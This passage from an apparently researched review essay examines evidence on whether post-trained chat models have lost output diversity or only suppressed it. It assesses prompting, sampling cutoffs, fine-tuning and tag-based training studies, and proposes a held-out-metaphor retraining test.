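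Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the model. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they stopped the Think versions from reasoning before answering. They report that this never restored diversity, but in their own figures the average distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This recovery may not be useful, since the quality of news summaries fell sharply without reasoning. However, they didn't test any prompt that asks for different answers, so their general conclusion doesn't follow.

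### Labelled stories from base and chat models

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting ideas. They collected stories beginning "Once upon a time" from eight base models and their chat versions. An LLM judge gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure. The researchers then averaged the entropies of the eight sets of labels.

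Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger chat models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking chat models to brainstorm ideas first made their stories more varied, and asking for several different stories in one conversation helped more. Neither prompt made their stories as varied as those of their base models.

This looks like a failure on both the prompting test and the base-model comparison. The labels make it harder to dismiss the gap as a difference in wording. But Springer and colleagues acknowledge that many base-model texts are poor or off topic, and a text that moves from a castle to a recipe can get unusual labels without containing a usable story. They didn't repeat the comparison with only the good stories. Averaging the attributes also combines names with plots, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from narrative structure and how much from repeated names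 such as Elara.

### Good answers hidden among bad ones

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a higher temperature doesn't bring out the missing ideas, if a chat model still has them. The model may spread its probability very unevenly over the good continuations, and it may rank some bad continuations above good ones.

An invented example shows how the first problem keeps a higher temperature from adding useful variety. Suppose one good answer has a probability of 90%, nine other good answers have 1% each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1%. At a temperature of 2, the software replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to total 100%. The nonsensical tokens' share then rises from 1% to 84%, while the nine other good answers' combined share falls from 9% to under 8%.

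When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked a Llama chat model for a random US state, the valid answers ranked above all the invalid ones. Software given the exact number of tokens to keep at each step could produce every state equally often, without any invalid answers. All the states were therefore available, and only their probabilities were wrong. This is a very clear case of suppression, although naming a state doesn't require inventing anything.

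The results for stories were less clear-cut. The researchers had a Qwen model begin a story with "In", forced it to continue with a token from further down its ranking, and let it finish. The token ranked 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", led to a story about the last human watering a fern, which an LLM judge gave full marks. But the token ranked 208th produced the typing error "Ineeded", so any cutoff that keeps the fern story also lets in that error and a lot of other nonsense.

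The losses build up as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each step, after 20 steps only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the good texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps where good and bad tokens are mixed.

To see how much variety the cutoffs had removed, the researchers used the judge's labels to allow only good tokens at the first two steps. The average embedding distance between replies was 0.40, compared with 0.25 for unfiltered sampling and 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied widely between requests and the judge agreed with people on only about 81% of 100 texts.

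This method doesn't fully meet the condition that the prompt mustn't supply the idea, because the forced token can suggest one. Forcing "Darth", for example, produced a story about Darth Vader. A rare opening also didn't guarantee a fresh story. Two of the eleven printed examples star Elara, including the one at the Eco-Station, and three feature a strange clock.

### Retraining: uncovering or teaching

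Several groups have made chat models more varied by training them further. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. They compared the models with people by a ratio:

R = collision probability for the model ÷ collision probability for people

A value of 1 means that the model repeats answers as often as people do. Three of the four models started with median values between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough training data, all four came close to 1. A second experiment used human solutions to programming tasks and compared the structure of the programs. The models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people. Training raised the values below 1 and lowered those above it, bringing both closer to 1.

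They also prove that the collision probabilities for the model and for people can't differ by more than the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model predicts people's answers. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that matches the human distribution closely enough must therefore give answers about as varied as people's.

This is useful for simulating surveys, but it doesn't show whether the variety was already in the model. The theorem holds no matter how the model came to fit the data. Survey questions usually offer a few fixed answers, so the models probably only had to adjust how often they gave each one. Programs are more like ideas, but the training data for that task contained the solutions that the models were supposed to produce.

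The OLMo versions provide an accidental retraining experiment. Instruct's supervised training started from the already narrowed Think model and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues report that this recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but the results varied widely between tasks. In their figures, the average distance between stories rose only from 0.24 to 0.28, recovering 12% of the drop from the base model's 0.54. Diversity fell further on two other tasks. The retraining was also extensive, and its examples, which other models wrote, supplied ideas as well.

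*PRISM* used a smaller training set of 10,000 writing prompts. For each prompt, a program chose a varied set of answers written by several other models. Training also added random noise to the input, so that different noise could lead to different answers. On an embedding scale from 0 to 100, the diversity of a Qwen model's stories rose from 30.2 to 41.4. But verbalized sampling raised the untrained model's score to 42.1, so that much variety didn't require retraining. Training improved quality more clearly, with a score of 51 out of 100 compared with 42 for verbalized sampling. Here, too, the other models' answers may have added plots that Qwen didn't have.

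The experiment with random first names gave better evidence that fine-tuning uncovers options the model already had, because most of the names that appeared afterward weren't in the fine-tuning data. This argument is weaker for plots and metaphors, because a model might learn from the examples how to invent new ones.

Springer and colleagues instead tried to prevent the narrowing. They trained small models from scratch on text with added tags for topics, places and characters. During post-training, the models learned to write replies that fitted the tags but were not trained to choose the tags, so their choice of tags should have stayed as varied as before. Given a request, these models write the tags first and then a story to match.

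| Story labels, average entropy | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary chat model | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Chat model trained with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Springer and colleagues report that the method closes about 85% of the gap between base and chat models at the largest model size, and 73% and 56% at the other two sizes. The printed stories suggest some loss of coherence. One begins with a soaring crime rate, followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

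The last two rows are the most relevant to whether the missing ideas are lost, because they describe the same model with the same weights. Its stories are about as uniform as an ordinary chat model's when it skips the tags, but most of the variety returns when it writes them first. So a model can give a narrow range of answers by default and still be able to produce a much wider one. This model was built to work that way, though, so the result doesn't show that commercial chat models can do the same.

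When Springer and colleagues added the tags only during post-training, the one-billion-parameter model reached an entropy of 7.06, compared with 6.64 for the ordinary chat model and 7.67 for the full method. They conclude that post-training alone can't recover the variety. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one method, particularly one that closed about two-fifths of the gap between the ordinary chat model and the full method.

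A cleaner retraining test would hold some ideas back. Researchers could list good metaphors that a base model produces and its chat version doesn't, fine-tune the chat version on half of them, and look for the other half in its replies. They would also need to give the same fine-tuning to a control model pretrained on text without the held-back metaphors. If both models then produced those metaphors equally often, the fine-tuning had probably taught them a general skill. If the chat model produced them much more often, it had probably kept them all along. Pretraining such a control would be impractical for a commercial model but possible at the sizes that Springer and colleagues trained.
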